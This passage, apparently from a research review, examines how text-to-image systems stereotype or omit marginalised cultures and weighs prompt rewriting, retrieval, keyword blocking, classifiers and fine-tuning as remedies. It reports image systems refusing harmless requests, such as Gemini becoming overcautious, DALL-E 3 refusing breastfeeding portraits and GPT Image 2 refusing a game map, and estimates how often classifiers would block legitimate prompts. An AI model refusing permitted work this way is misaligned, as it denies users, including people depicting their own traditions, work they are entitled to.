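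The scores only partly match the study's abstract, which stresses that non-Western and non-Anglophone places fare worst. Markedness was highest for Finland with prompts in Finnish, at up to 0.47, with the Middle East and North Africa close behind. Flattening was highest for Finland with prompts in Swedish, at 0.55, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages with every system. In the Swiss and Nordic prompts, only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary was distinctive, but the ten most distinctive words covered 77% to 96% of the prompts. Some Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening, so the rewriters changed those prompts a lot but varied the changes more with the subject.

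Part of the Finnish result may be noise. GPT-Image-1.5 rewrote some prompts in their original language, and the researchers had to translate them back by machine. One of the model's ten most distinctive words for Finland is "henkil", which looks like a cut-off form of the Finnish word for "person".

The scores also measure repetition rather than harm. If Switzerland and Uganda had equal flattening scores, for example, those scores would not show that Ugandan raters in the Gemini test found their pictures more demeaning than Swiss raters found theirs. The Swiss results still include plain errors. "Lederhosen" is among Imagen 4's ten most distinctive words for Switzerland when the prompts are in French or Italian. Nobody has checked whether a rewriter also added the lederhosen in Gemini's picture of a Swiss person.

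More importantly for marginalised traditions, DALL-E 3's lists name ethnic groups within countries. For China they include "uighur", "hui", "zhuang", "manchu" and "tibetan", for Cameroon "fulani" (a West African people, many of them traditionally cattle herders), for Morocco "berber" and for Australia "aboriginal". The other two systems' lists have almost no such terms. The likely cause is an instruction to the rewriter, reproduced in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, to specify traits such as gender and race where bias has been a problem. This rewriting can reduce omission, because a Tibetan or Fulani person may appear even when the user named only the country. But the image model still has to draw that person, and the rewriter's instructions don't supply any knowledge of Tibetan dress that the model lacks.

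### Does the rewriting cause the stereotyped pictures?

Across the three systems, between 33% and 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of a country's pictures were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts. The rest, more than half, came from the image model or from the program that described the pictures. Even where the words overlap, the rewritten prompt may not have caused the stereotype in the picture, since the rewriting model and the image model learned from similar web data and could have produced the same stereotype independently.

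To separate the rewriter's effect from the image model's, Urman and colleagues used SDXL and Flux 2, openly available image models that they could run without a rewriter. Each model generated images from the original prompts and from GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them. The researchers computed flattening from a vision-language model's descriptions of the images. The revised prompts raised average flattening from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux 2.

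| Country | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | Flux 2, original | Flux 2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so this test seems to add prevalence and spread instead of averaging them. Its figures therefore can't be compared with the 0.55 for Finland.

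Only the text differs within each pair of pictures, which is strong evidence that the rewriting causes the change. Union Jacks appeared in the descriptions of about 12% of Flux 2's British pictures from the original prompts and 40% from the revised ones, and "desert" rose from none of the Australian pictures to 14%. But the UK accounts for about 80% of the total rise with Flux 2 and about half of it with SDXL. India, the only non-Western country in the test, changed little because the image models already filled its pictures with bindis and dhotis (a wrapped garment for men) without being asked. With SDXL, rewriting even removed "unpaved" from the descriptions of Indian pictures, where it had appeared in 7% of the originals, while "marigold" and "rickshaw" became distinctive only after revision.

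The test shows that rewriting adds stereotypes, and the evidence is strongest for countries that image models otherwise draw with few stereotypes. Where the image model already reduces a tradition to a few symbols, switching off the rewriter would probably leave most of the stereotype in place. This is an extrapolation from India, and the test included no pastoral or Indigenous traditions.

The researchers later added Switzerland to see whether the effect held outside English-speaking countries. They compared pictures from three kinds of prompt: one in German, French or Italian, the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, and the rewritten English prompt. Changing only the language added words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting added "lederhosen" and "fondue". One small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, wrote all the revised text in these tests, and a larger one might write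 less predictable prompts.

The descriptions are another weak point because the program that wrote them can't report details it doesn't recognise. For example, a program that recognises the Union Jack but not the Buddhist wheel in the crown of a Mongolian ger would record the stereotype and miss the mistake. Urman and colleagues compared 150 descriptions with the pictures and found no invented cultural details. The same program described both halves of every pair, so a constant bias should largely cancel out.

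*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* offers some independent support. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2% of OpenAI's revised prompts behind pictures with impractical clothes and in 4.7% of the others, though this is only a correlation. WORLDVIEW's results don't cover OpenAI's newer image models, such as gpt-image-2.5, which the company's *Image generation* guide listed by September 2026.

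### Rewriting to add diversity

Rewriting can presumably insert corrections as well as stereotypes, and companies tried this early. In July 2022 OpenAI announced, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender. With it, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the system added words such as "Black" or "female" to the prompt without showing the user.

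In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, about three weeks after launching it, because of complaints about the race of historical figures in its pictures, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

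Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and didn't mention rewritten prompts. The report in the AI Incident Database suggested that Gemini was adding terms such as "South Asian" to prompts, but it relied partly on someone who had got the chatbot to describe its own workings. Such descriptions are unreliable, so the episode is weaker evidence about rewriting than people often assume.

Even when such rewriting works as planned, it changes people more than settings. Asked for "a family", DALL-E 3's rewriter described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle-Eastern children having a picnic in a park with sandwiches, lemonade and a checked blanket. The picnic is Western, and the description includes no food or customs from the family's other cultures.

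### Rewriting from documented facts

A rewriter could instead look up the named thing and describe it. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) argues that multilingual image models often contain cultural knowledge that a bare noun in the prompt doesn't activate. If so, adding a few well-chosen words might be enough. A description can also help when the model hasn't learned the name, as long as it can draw the parts.

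Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, tested automatic prompt rewriting on 25 objects and customs from each of eight countries. Their program looks up each object or custom on Wikipedia, and elsewhere on the web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model turns the result into a prompt and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, background, purpose, visual details, and comparison with a well-known object. It then revises the prompt until the total passes 40, or stops after five rounds.

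Sixty-six people with experience of the countries ranked four versions of each picture, all generated by Stable Diffusion 2. The original prompt had an average rank of 2.73 for how well the picture represented the culture, and the fully refined prompt had 2.18, where 1 is best. The refined version beat the original in 61% of comparisons. Adding the retrieved text without refining it made pictures match their descriptions slightly worse than the original prompt did (an average rank of 2.66 against 2.53), probably because the text included irrelevant details.

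The gains were larger for nouns that are rare in Stable Diffusion's training captions. This is encouraging for marginalised traditions, but a noun can be rare in English captions without belonging to one. Of the German nouns, 40% fell into the rarest quarter, the same share as for Pakistan.

A retest of Culture-TRIP on newer image models gave mixed results. Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, wrote 50 prompts, each naming one Vietnamese object or custom, with a list of visible features the picture should show. A person checked each list, and a vision-language model judged the pictures against it. On FLUX.1-dev, Culture-TRIP's rewritten prompts raised the share of required features that appeared in the pictures, but the average score for relevance to Vietnam stayed at 2.50 out of 5, while the score for relevance to China rose from 2.54 to 3.08.

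Thai and colleagues didn't investigate why. One possible cause is Culture-TRIP's fifth criterion, which rewards comparing the object with something famous. That may well be something Chinese for a Vietnamese object, and would quite likely be the Mongolian ger for a Kazakh yurt. The rewriter would then be mixing the two cultures in the prompt itself.

SAVIER, the method that Thai and colleagues propose, checks the first picture before correcting it. One call to a language model selects sourced cultural features and the details the user asked for. A second describes the picture without access to the prompt, and a third proposes up to three corrections. The image model then generates a new picture using the corrections and reference photographs. The researchers also tested the photographs without the corrections to separate the effects of the two.

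| What the image model received | Required features shown, SDXL | Required features shown, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9% | 44.8% |
| Culture-TRIP prompt | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| Culture-TRIP prompt and photographs | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Corrected prompt and photographs (SAVIER) | 69.6% | 67.3% |

The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement over Culture-TRIP came from showing the model a photograph, so for many of these objects a written description wasn't enough. The test used one picture per prompt and no human raters, and results for individual objects varied widely. The score for a tower built by the Cham, a minority people in Vietnam, rose from 66.7% to 100% on SDXL but fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on FLUX.1-dev.

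Retrieval of this kind seems to help most where image models are weakest. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), which uses 20,000 prompts with stored search results, reports that models fail disproportionately often on regional festivals, Indigenous art forms and non-Latin scripts, and that searching before drawing can improve the results.

These methods mainly address distortion when a tradition is named. If the prompt contains no cultural noun, they have nothing to look up, so "a house" would still produce no yurts. They could cause a filter to refuse a prompt if the retrieved description of a Mongolian *khas* adds the word "swastika". They also need sources. Wikipedia has cultural gaps, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, and SAVIER needs suitable photographs and a person to check the list of features for every new object. A rewriter would have nothing to retrieve for a pattern that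 only one group of herders uses and nobody has photographed and labelled.

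## What keyword blocking does and does not change

Keyword blocking is the easiest remedy to implement, because it needs only a list of words and a rule for handling matches. Developers can discard training images whose captions contain a listed word, and a system can refuse a prompt that contains one or withhold a finished image that matches a forbidden subject.

Blocking keywords in prompts can stop a request, but it doesn't teach the model anything. If an image model never learned how the roof poles of a Kazakh yurt meet the crown, it will draw them just as badly after the company adds a blocklist. Checks on finished pictures are a partial exception, while keyword lists applied to training captions can make the problem worse.

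### Discarding training data

The best measurement of what keyword blocking removes comes from text, not images. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's makers had dropped every page that contained a word from a list first created to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

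The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned each page its most likely dialect, so the labels are rough and don't identify the writers. Still, the gap between African American and white-aligned English is nearly sevenfold. In a small sample of removed pages, most of those that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not. The paper advises against using blocklists on web data at all.

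Captions are much shorter than web pages, so a blocklist would catch a smaller share of them, but it could make the same mistakes. A rule against "swastika" would discard photographs of Mongolian furniture with the *khas* on it. Many archive photographs of Roma carry the word "Gypsy", and older ones of Sámi carry "Lapp", which many Sámi find offensive. If the list treats those words as slurs, it will discard these photographs too. When a people has few captioned pictures, losing some of them will probably make the model draw that people less often and less accurately.

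Filtering captions by keyword could also remove some bad pictures. A developer who dropped captions containing "Aborigine" might have removed some of the Adobe Stock pictures with invented body markings. But pictures with the same markings and a more polite label would remain.

### Refusing prompts

Blocking keywords in prompts can't reduce how often a model leaves out marginalised traditions by default, because a prompt like "a house" contains nothing to block. It can't prevent many stereotypes either, for the same reason. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) gives ten cases in which prompts that mentioned no group produced stereotyped pictures.

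Prompts that name a culture seldom contain an offensive word. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of image-model failures gathered with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India, where 524 people submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. The organisers steered participants towards prompts that looked harmless, so the collection can't show how often such prompts fail, but it does show that a word list would have found little to block. Two of the prompts were simply "masala dose", a filled pancake from South India, and "Yakshagana artist", a performer in a dance-drama from Karnataka.

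Another prompt was "A fulani crook in a forest". "Crook" presumably means a criminal here, but it can also mean a herder's staff, and many Fulani herd cattle. A keyword list that included the word would block prompts that use either meaning.

Kazakh clothing is an even harder case for keyword blocking. In five of the eight groups in *Back to the Communities*, including the one from Kazakhstan, participants complained that the clothes were too heavily patterned and didn't match what people of different ages and places wear now. They said this even of garments that did belong to their culture. The only word left to block in those prompts would have been the country's name.

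Meta may have tried keyword blocking in April 2024, after a reporter for The Verge found that Instagram's image generator made everyone Asian, even when the prompt asked for an Asian man with a white wife. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reports that the next day the same prompts produced only an error message, as did simpler ones such as "Asian man in suit" and "Asian woman shopping". A colleague got the same result. "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit" also failed. About forty minutes later, "Asian man" worked again, and "Asian man and white woman" again produced two Asian people.

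Meta never explained the error, so it may have been an ordinary fault. The OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* collects the press coverage but doesn't establish the cause. If Meta did block the words, people who only wanted a picture of a man in a suit got a refusal instead of a distorted image, and the distortion was still there when the block ended.

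### Judging the whole prompt

A prompt classifier processes the whole sentence, so in principle it could distinguish "crook" meaning a thief from "crook" meaning a staff. Velugubantla, Sonani and Sathvik (2025), in *AI Tools Can Generate Misculture Visuals!*, built a dataset for training one. They define a "misculture prompt" as one that produces a picture misrepresenting or insulting a culture. They screen prompts rather than change the image model because changing the model might lower image quality.

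Two journalists trained three language researchers in how people misrepresent cultures. The researchers wrote 1,600 prompts, half of them misculture prompts (ones that misrepresent a culture), and three language models produced several thousand more. Pairs of annotators labelled each prompt after looking at a picture generated from it. The final set has 7,279 prompts, though the paper also gives the total as 7,779, which doesn't match the sum of the two classes. About 65% of the prompts concern Indian cultures, and all are in English. GPT-3.5, given a few worked examples, was the best of six language models and labelled 73.34% of the test prompts correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

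That figure is the share of prompts that GPT-3.5 labelled correctly, though the paper's conclusion describes it as accuracy in representing cultural elements in the generated pictures. The study did not test whether the pictures improved.

One of its examples, "Naadam Festival celebrating the cultural practices of Mongolian nomads", is labelled safe. Naadam is Mongolia's summer festival of wrestling, horse racing and archery, and nothing in the wording is offensive. The classifier would let the prompt through, but an image model could still put the wrestlers in Kazakh dress or draw the wrong tent behind them. A prompt about the Waiwai, an Indigenous people of Brazil and Guyana, hunting with "ancient blowgun techniques" is also labelled safe, although it places a living people in the distant past.

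The prompts labelled unsafe include Buddhist nuns in neon tracksuits doing Zumba at a nightclub, and an African tribe worshipping a Boeing 747. In both, the user requests the mockery. A classifier trained on these examples may help block such requests, but the audits described earlier found most distortions in pictures of birthday parties, weddings and breakfasts.

### Why 73% accuracy would block mostly good prompts

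Even for blocking mockery, a classifier with this accuracy would be hard to use. Half the prompts in the test set are bad, but the great majority in ordinary use are presumably fine. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 prompts are bad, and that the classifier is right 73% of the time on good and bad prompts alike. It would catch 73 of the bad prompts, but it would also block 27% of the 9,900 good ones, or 2,673. Under 3% of the 2,746 blocked prompts would be bad.

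The general formula, where b is the share of prompts that are bad, c the share of bad prompts that the classifier catches and g the share of good prompts that it passes, is:

share of blocks that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × (1 − g))

| Share of prompts that are bad | Share of blocks that are right, at 73% |
|---|---|
| 50% (about the test set's mix) | 73% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |

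The 1% share of bad prompts is an assumption, and the real share surely varies by product. The paper's precision and recall don't quite match its accuracy, and using them instead puts the share of correct blocks at about 2.3%. For half of the blocks to be correct when 1% of prompts are bad, the classifier would have to allow 99.3% of good prompts while catching 73% of bad ones.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would presumably do much better, but it would also have to do so in languages other than English and for cultures outside India. A classifier for cultural offence is most likely to flag prompts that name a culture, so many of the 2,673 wrongly refused requests would probably come from people asking for pictures of their own traditions.

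### How often systems refuse harmless requests

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts about stigmatised people and subjects to five systems: Midjourney, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. The systems censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Much of this censorship concerned bodies. For example, every system except Midjourney refused a portrait of a breastfeeding baby.

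Only three of 20 prompts about ethnicity and religion were moderated, and all three are associated with Muslims: a person reading the Koran in public, a person from Gaza and a "fundamentalist Muslim". No system moderated the matching prompts about the Bible, the Torah, Israel, and fundamentalist Christians and Jews. But none moderated portraits of a Uighur, a Rohingya, a Roma person or people wearing a hijab or a burka either, so the evidence for a bias against Muslims is weak. A prompt also counts as moderated if even one of the five systems interfered, for example by returning fewer pictures than usual, and the study didn't repeat prompts to see how much the results varied.

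Naming a people didn't usually trigger a refusal, which is mildly good news for marginalised traditions. Neither did prompts for traditional African tribal art, the temple sculptures at Khajuraho in India or Indigenous Australian rock art with human figures. But all five systems refused every prompt that contained "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Riccio and colleagues suspect that the systems were simply matching words. They also found that the refusals didn't always follow the companies' published rules.

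For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 harmless prompts designed to look risky and tested five systems on 1,800 of them. They kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, so the refusal rates below are much higher than ordinary users would see. The last column covers a separate set of 1,785 harmful prompts, where a response counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models classified its picture as harmless.

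| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, "discrimination" category | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 34.5% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 13.0% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 11.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a basic trade-off, but the developer version of DALL-E 3 did better than both FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 on harmless and harmful prompts. They credit a text filter that uses a language model. DALL-E 3's web version refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 67% of the harmful ones.

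The "discrimination" category is the most relevant to culture, but its prompts are harmless and odd, such as one about a Buddhist monk failing to walk through a wall. They test how systems react to a group's name in a strange sentence. The same systems might well have accepted a plain request for a monk.

WORLDVIEW's everyday prompts are a better guide to ordinary use. Urman and colleagues recorded 152 refusals from DALL-E 3 and 105 from GPT-Image-1.5, a rate under 2% for each. Almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals were for political prompts, where the rate was 72% for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine with prompts in Ukrainian and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. These rates are probably shares of attempts, since the team tried to get five pictures for each prompt, and 72% of the 20 political prompts in each setting would not be a whole number.

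Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so the pattern in DALL-E 3 may have more to do with international disputes than with forms of government. The prompts were also in local languages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the place from that of the language. The paper's main text reports a political skew for GPT-Image-1.5 too, but its appendix reports refusal rates of 20% or less in the worst-affected categories and "no major skews".

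None of these settings is specific to a nomadic or Indigenous people. However, a herders' protest over grazing land is as political as an election, so a user who wants to illustrate the protest could trigger the same check.

Newer models still over-refuse. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive storytelling, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a word list caused such a refusal. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which a queer artist asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times. The system refused five times, whereas a plain word list would have blocked every request or none.

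Companies' explanations of why they block certain prompts don't clarify much. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Bing's image generator blocked prompts containing "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but generated images of Caligula, Nero and Genghis Khan. Microsoft replied that its cautious approach "may block prompts that could be harmful even if not perceived that way".

### Offensive scenes without an offensive word

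Keyword blocking also misses scenes that look innocent to outsiders but are insulting in one place. For *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) turned documented examples of these, such as gestures and political codes, into 10,709 prompts for ordinary-looking scenes. Native speakers from each region checked that the scenes were harmful there. Another 2,648 prompts were harmful in ways that anyone could recognise.

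A language model then scored how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 10, once with no cultural role and once as a fictional anthropologist from the region concerned. Without the role, it scored the culture-specific prompts 0.82 points lower on average, while its scores for the other prompts agreed. Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in moderation systems already in use.

The difference of 0.8 points is modest, and the anthropologists are AI personas. The gap also shrank when the shared task included an instruction to look for cultural meaning, so a general moderator might find much of the hidden meaning if instructed to. None of the six regions is Central Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or Oceania, so the benchmark doesn't measure how moderators treat most of the traditions discussed here.

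A single global standard can also be too strict. On an older set of prompts, a general judge scored requests for health advice 6.8 out of 10 for harm, while the judges for North America, South Asia and East Asia gave them between 3.2 and 4.1. Some local meanings don't belong in a global rule. In one of the PLACES workshops, for example, Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of an association between cats and witchcraft.

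### Checking the finished picture

A word list only checks text, so checking the output requires a model that can process images. The open-source checker that Cheng and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion 3.5 works much like a blocklist for images. It uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to a fixed set of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual, and it let through nearly everything in their tests. Adding "yurt with the wrong crown" to the set probably wouldn't work, since CLIP would have to be able to tell the right crown from the wrong one.

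A better check could improve the images users see without changing the image model. Going by GPT-4o's results on the *Kasavu* sarees, if a system showed users only the sarees GPT-4o approved, about half would be correct instead of one in eight.

Using a checker to select pictures requires generating extra ones. Even a perfect checker would need about eight attempts on average to find a good saree, and it might never find a good Kerala snake boat, which none of the models drew correctly. Selection therefore works best for traditions that the model can already draw occasionally. It doesn't reduce omission, where no single picture is at fault, and it can add refusals.

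### Where refusing is the right answer

Blocking makes most sense when the request itself is the problem. Few people need a picture from a prompt containing a racial slur, and refusing such prompts does users little harm. Exceptions, as noted in the C4 study, include a teacher illustrating the history of racism and people who have reclaimed a slur.

The case for keyword blocking is stronger for sacred images. An accurate picture of an Aboriginal body design or a Wandjina may be no more welcome than an inaccurate one. If a community has asked that nobody generate such images, only refusal respects the request, and better training data would work against it. A keyword list also has an advantage over a classifier here, because the community can read and correct it if the company publishes it.

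A keyword list would catch only requests that use a listed name, and the maker of the fake Wandjina may never have typed it. Names also differ between languages and spellings. *Back to the Communities* writes "Qazaqstan" where most English texts have "Kazakhstan", and writers use both "Uighur" and "Uyghur". If only one spelling is on the list, the system refuses requests that use it but accepts the same requests with the other spelling.

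Adding more names to a blocklist causes accidental matches. *Khas* means "swastika" in Mongolian, but in Indonesian it means "typical", as in *makanan khas*, a region's typical food. It is also the name of a people in Nepal. Blocking the word to exclude a harmless Mongolian ornament would also block Indonesian requests for pictures of local dishes.

### Flagging words instead of blocking them

Museums have a similar problem with old catalogue entries. DE-BIAS, a European heritage project, built a tool that searches collection descriptions for contentious terms and explains why each one is a problem. The tool leaves the record in place, and a curator decides what to do about it.

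An image generator could do the same with prompts. Someone who typed "Gypsy caravan" would get the picture with a note that many Roma find "Gypsy" offensive. In the worked example, the 2,673 people with good prompts would see an unnecessary note, which is annoying but much better than a refusal. The note would not make the picture more accurate.

The closest evidence on how people feel about warnings comes from a survey in *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) about pictures of transgender and other non-cisgender people. Respondents gave an average satisfaction score of 3.0 to a warning that the picture might be offensive, 2.5 to ignoring all gender words in the prompt, and a lower score still to ignoring only the words for non-cisgender people. Respondents called ignoring the words erasure, but some also felt that a warning on every picture would suggest that being transgender was itself offensive.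 A note on every prompt that mentions Roma could give the same impression, so it would have to explain the contentious word without commenting on the people.

Flagging could do more for training data. Instead of discarding a photograph captioned "Lapp", a developer could keep it and correct the caption to "Sámi", so that the model associates the picture with the name the Sámi use for themselves. This takes longer than deletion because someone has to look at the pictures. A photograph labelled "Gypsy" may show a Roma family, Irish Travellers or an actor in costume, so a program that swapped the words automatically would get some captions wrong.

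## What training on a curated dataset does and does not change

Unlike keyword blocking, training on a curated dataset changes the image model itself, so in principle it can teach the model how the roof poles of a Kazakh yurt meet the crown. Only the few companies that build base models can change the web-scale mix of training images that shapes a model's default output. Everyone else has to fine-tune a finished base model, and most projects that have done this for a particular culture used LoRA.

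### How LoRA changes a model

An image model consists largely of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grids. LoRA leaves the original grid W alone and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns, so together they hold 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. A reduces a list of 768 numbers to 8, and B expands it back to 768. This limits both how much the add-on can memorise and how much it can learn. One of the two grids usually starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour.

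Users can multiply BA, the change LoRA adds to the base model's weights W, by a strength setting to make the correction weaker or stronger. Setting it to zero or deleting the add-on fully restores the base model's behaviour. This makes LoRA easy to try, but it improves pictures only for people who load the add-on, which users of a commercial chatbot normally can't do. What the base model learned about "a Kazakh yurt" also stays in W, so the correction has to outweigh it.

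### Training a model against its own stereotypes

In *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues used the base model's stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. They began with a collection of captioned pictures, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB). For each country, at least five people who had lived there for five years or more chose pictures from Google searches or their own photographs and wrote the captions. The pictures cover nine categories, including food, clothing, cities and festivals, with both traditional and modern examples. According to the paper's supplement, CCUB has 924 pictures from six countries, with between 134 and 189 for each.

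The team trained a separate LoRA add-on for each country on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Training combined the usual practice at removing noise from real pictures with a penalty against memorising. For example, the CCUB caption for one picture describes a woman in a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, offering tea to another woman, while a captioning program described it as "two girls sitting at a table, in China". The penalty pushes the model to make similar predictions for both captions, so it can't simply tie the detailed caption to that one picture.

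The contrastive part works on finished pictures. At every tenth step, the model partly hides a real photograph under noise and redraws it. A vision network then measures how far the redrawn picture is from the photograph, and how far it is from the base model's own pictures of the same scene. To keep the comparison on cultural details, the team estimated the depth of each part of the photograph and made the base model follow the same layout. They discarded any base-model picture that came out too close to the real one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

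loss = max( d(new, real) − λ × d(new, stereotype) + m, 0 )

Here d is the distance between two pictures, λ sets how much the stereotype counts and m is a safety margin. For example, with λ = 1 and m = 0.2, a new picture that is 0.5 from the real photograph and 0.4 from the stereotype has a loss of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so training pushes the model towards the photograph. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is set to zero and training stops pushing the model.

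About 50 people from five of the countries then ranked four pictures for each prompt, where 1 was best. For cultural representation, the average rank was 3.07 for the base model, 2.56 for the version with only the memorising penalty, and 1.84 for the full method. All the fine-tuned versions used the same CCUB pictures, so the improvement from 2.56 to 1.84 came from the training method, not better data. Raters found the simpler version's picture less offensive than the base model's 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

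The table also includes an automatic score, Kernel Inception Distance, which is similar to FID. A lower value means that the generated pictures, as a set, are closer to the CCUB pictures.

| Country | Pictures in CCUB | Raters | Distance, base model | Distance, full method | Version the raters preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 189 | 11 | 25.2 | 14.7 | Full method |
| Korea | 162 | 13 | 28.1 | 17.4 | Full method |
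| India | 148 | 10 | 40.0 | 18.3 | Without the contrastive part |
| Nigeria | 140 | 9 | 32.7 | 23.3 | Full method |
| Mexico | 134 | 7 | 25.8 | 24.4 | Full method |

The automatic distance score doesn't always match the raters' judgments. The distance for Mexico hardly changed, yet Mexican raters ranked the full method first. India had the largest improvement in distance, but its raters were the only ones who preferred the version without the contrastive part. One possible reason is that the base model's pictures of India contain accurate details as well as stereotypes, and the contrastive loss pushes the model away from both. It's also unclear whether the test pictures used for the score were separate from the training ones, because the supplement describes a test set of 150 pictures per country, which is more than the whole collection for India, Nigeria or Mexico.

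The human rankings are better evidence, but they only put pictures in order, so the best of four wrong pictures still ranks first. The base model dates from 2022. The team briefly tried Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and XL and saw a minor improvement only with XL. They thought the versions performed similarly because their training data was similar. How much SCoFT would add to a current model is unknown. The five countries in the ranking are all large, and none of the categories covers a nomadic or Indigenous people within them.

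### Ornament from a few hundred pictures or fewer

Several projects have applied LoRA to one kind of ornament. In *LoRA-Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion for High-Fidelity Digitization of Classic Mongolian Patterns*, Liu and Huang (2025) report training an add-on for FLUX.1-dev on eight pictures, chosen from more than 600 that they had gathered, many of them in museums in Inner Mongolia, China. Elsewhere the paper gives the best training set as 12 pictures.

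Without the add-on, the base model's patterns had an FID of 85.2 against real ones. With the add-on and carefully written prompts, the FID fell to 29.7 in one experiment and 10.35 in another that seems to use the same set-up. Liu and Huang don't explain the difference. They also say that LoRA trains about 3% of the weights, but the matrix sizes they give work out at just over 6%. Neither discrepancy means that the method failed, as the drop from 85.2 is still large. Eight pictures may well be enough to teach a model to arrange ram's-horn curves in a regular grid.

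Thirty professionals then rated two series of the new patterns on a scale from −2 to 2, and the series averaged 1.43 and 1.29 for cultural connotation. The paper doesn't say whether any of the professionals were Mongolian, and they rated no patterns from the base model for comparison. The prompts also list modernity and simplicity among the things for the model to leave out, so a plain or contemporary Mongolian design would count as a mistake.

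Miao batik is wax-resist dyeing by the Miao, a minority people of southern China. For *Adaptive Stylized Image Generation for Traditional Miao Batik* (2025), a team in Macau and Glasgow collected 649 pictures in nine categories, such as birds, drums and dragons, and used them to train an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fifteen people compared the results with pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E 3, the Chinese system Doubao and the unmodified base model. One was a batik artist whom the Chinese state recognises as a national-level inheritor of the craft. The adapted model scored clearly higher than the others on every criterion, including cultural fidelity, and its flower patterns averaged 6.15 out of 7.

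This panel had more relevant expertise than most, although two recognised inheritors had also advised on the dataset, and the paper doesn't say whether one of them later served as a rater. The tests stayed close to the training data. Raters saw birds, flowers, fish and butterflies, all categories in the dataset. A separate test on "unseen" prompts asked for a phoenix, a spiral and a wave, still as batik, but the paper's example of a training label gives "phoenix" as the symbol for a bird.

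The team automatically compared generated patterns with the same collection it had trained on, and reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels. If the team calculated this figure in the usual way, the typical error is about 9 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel. A model could hardly get that close to a particular picture without copying it.

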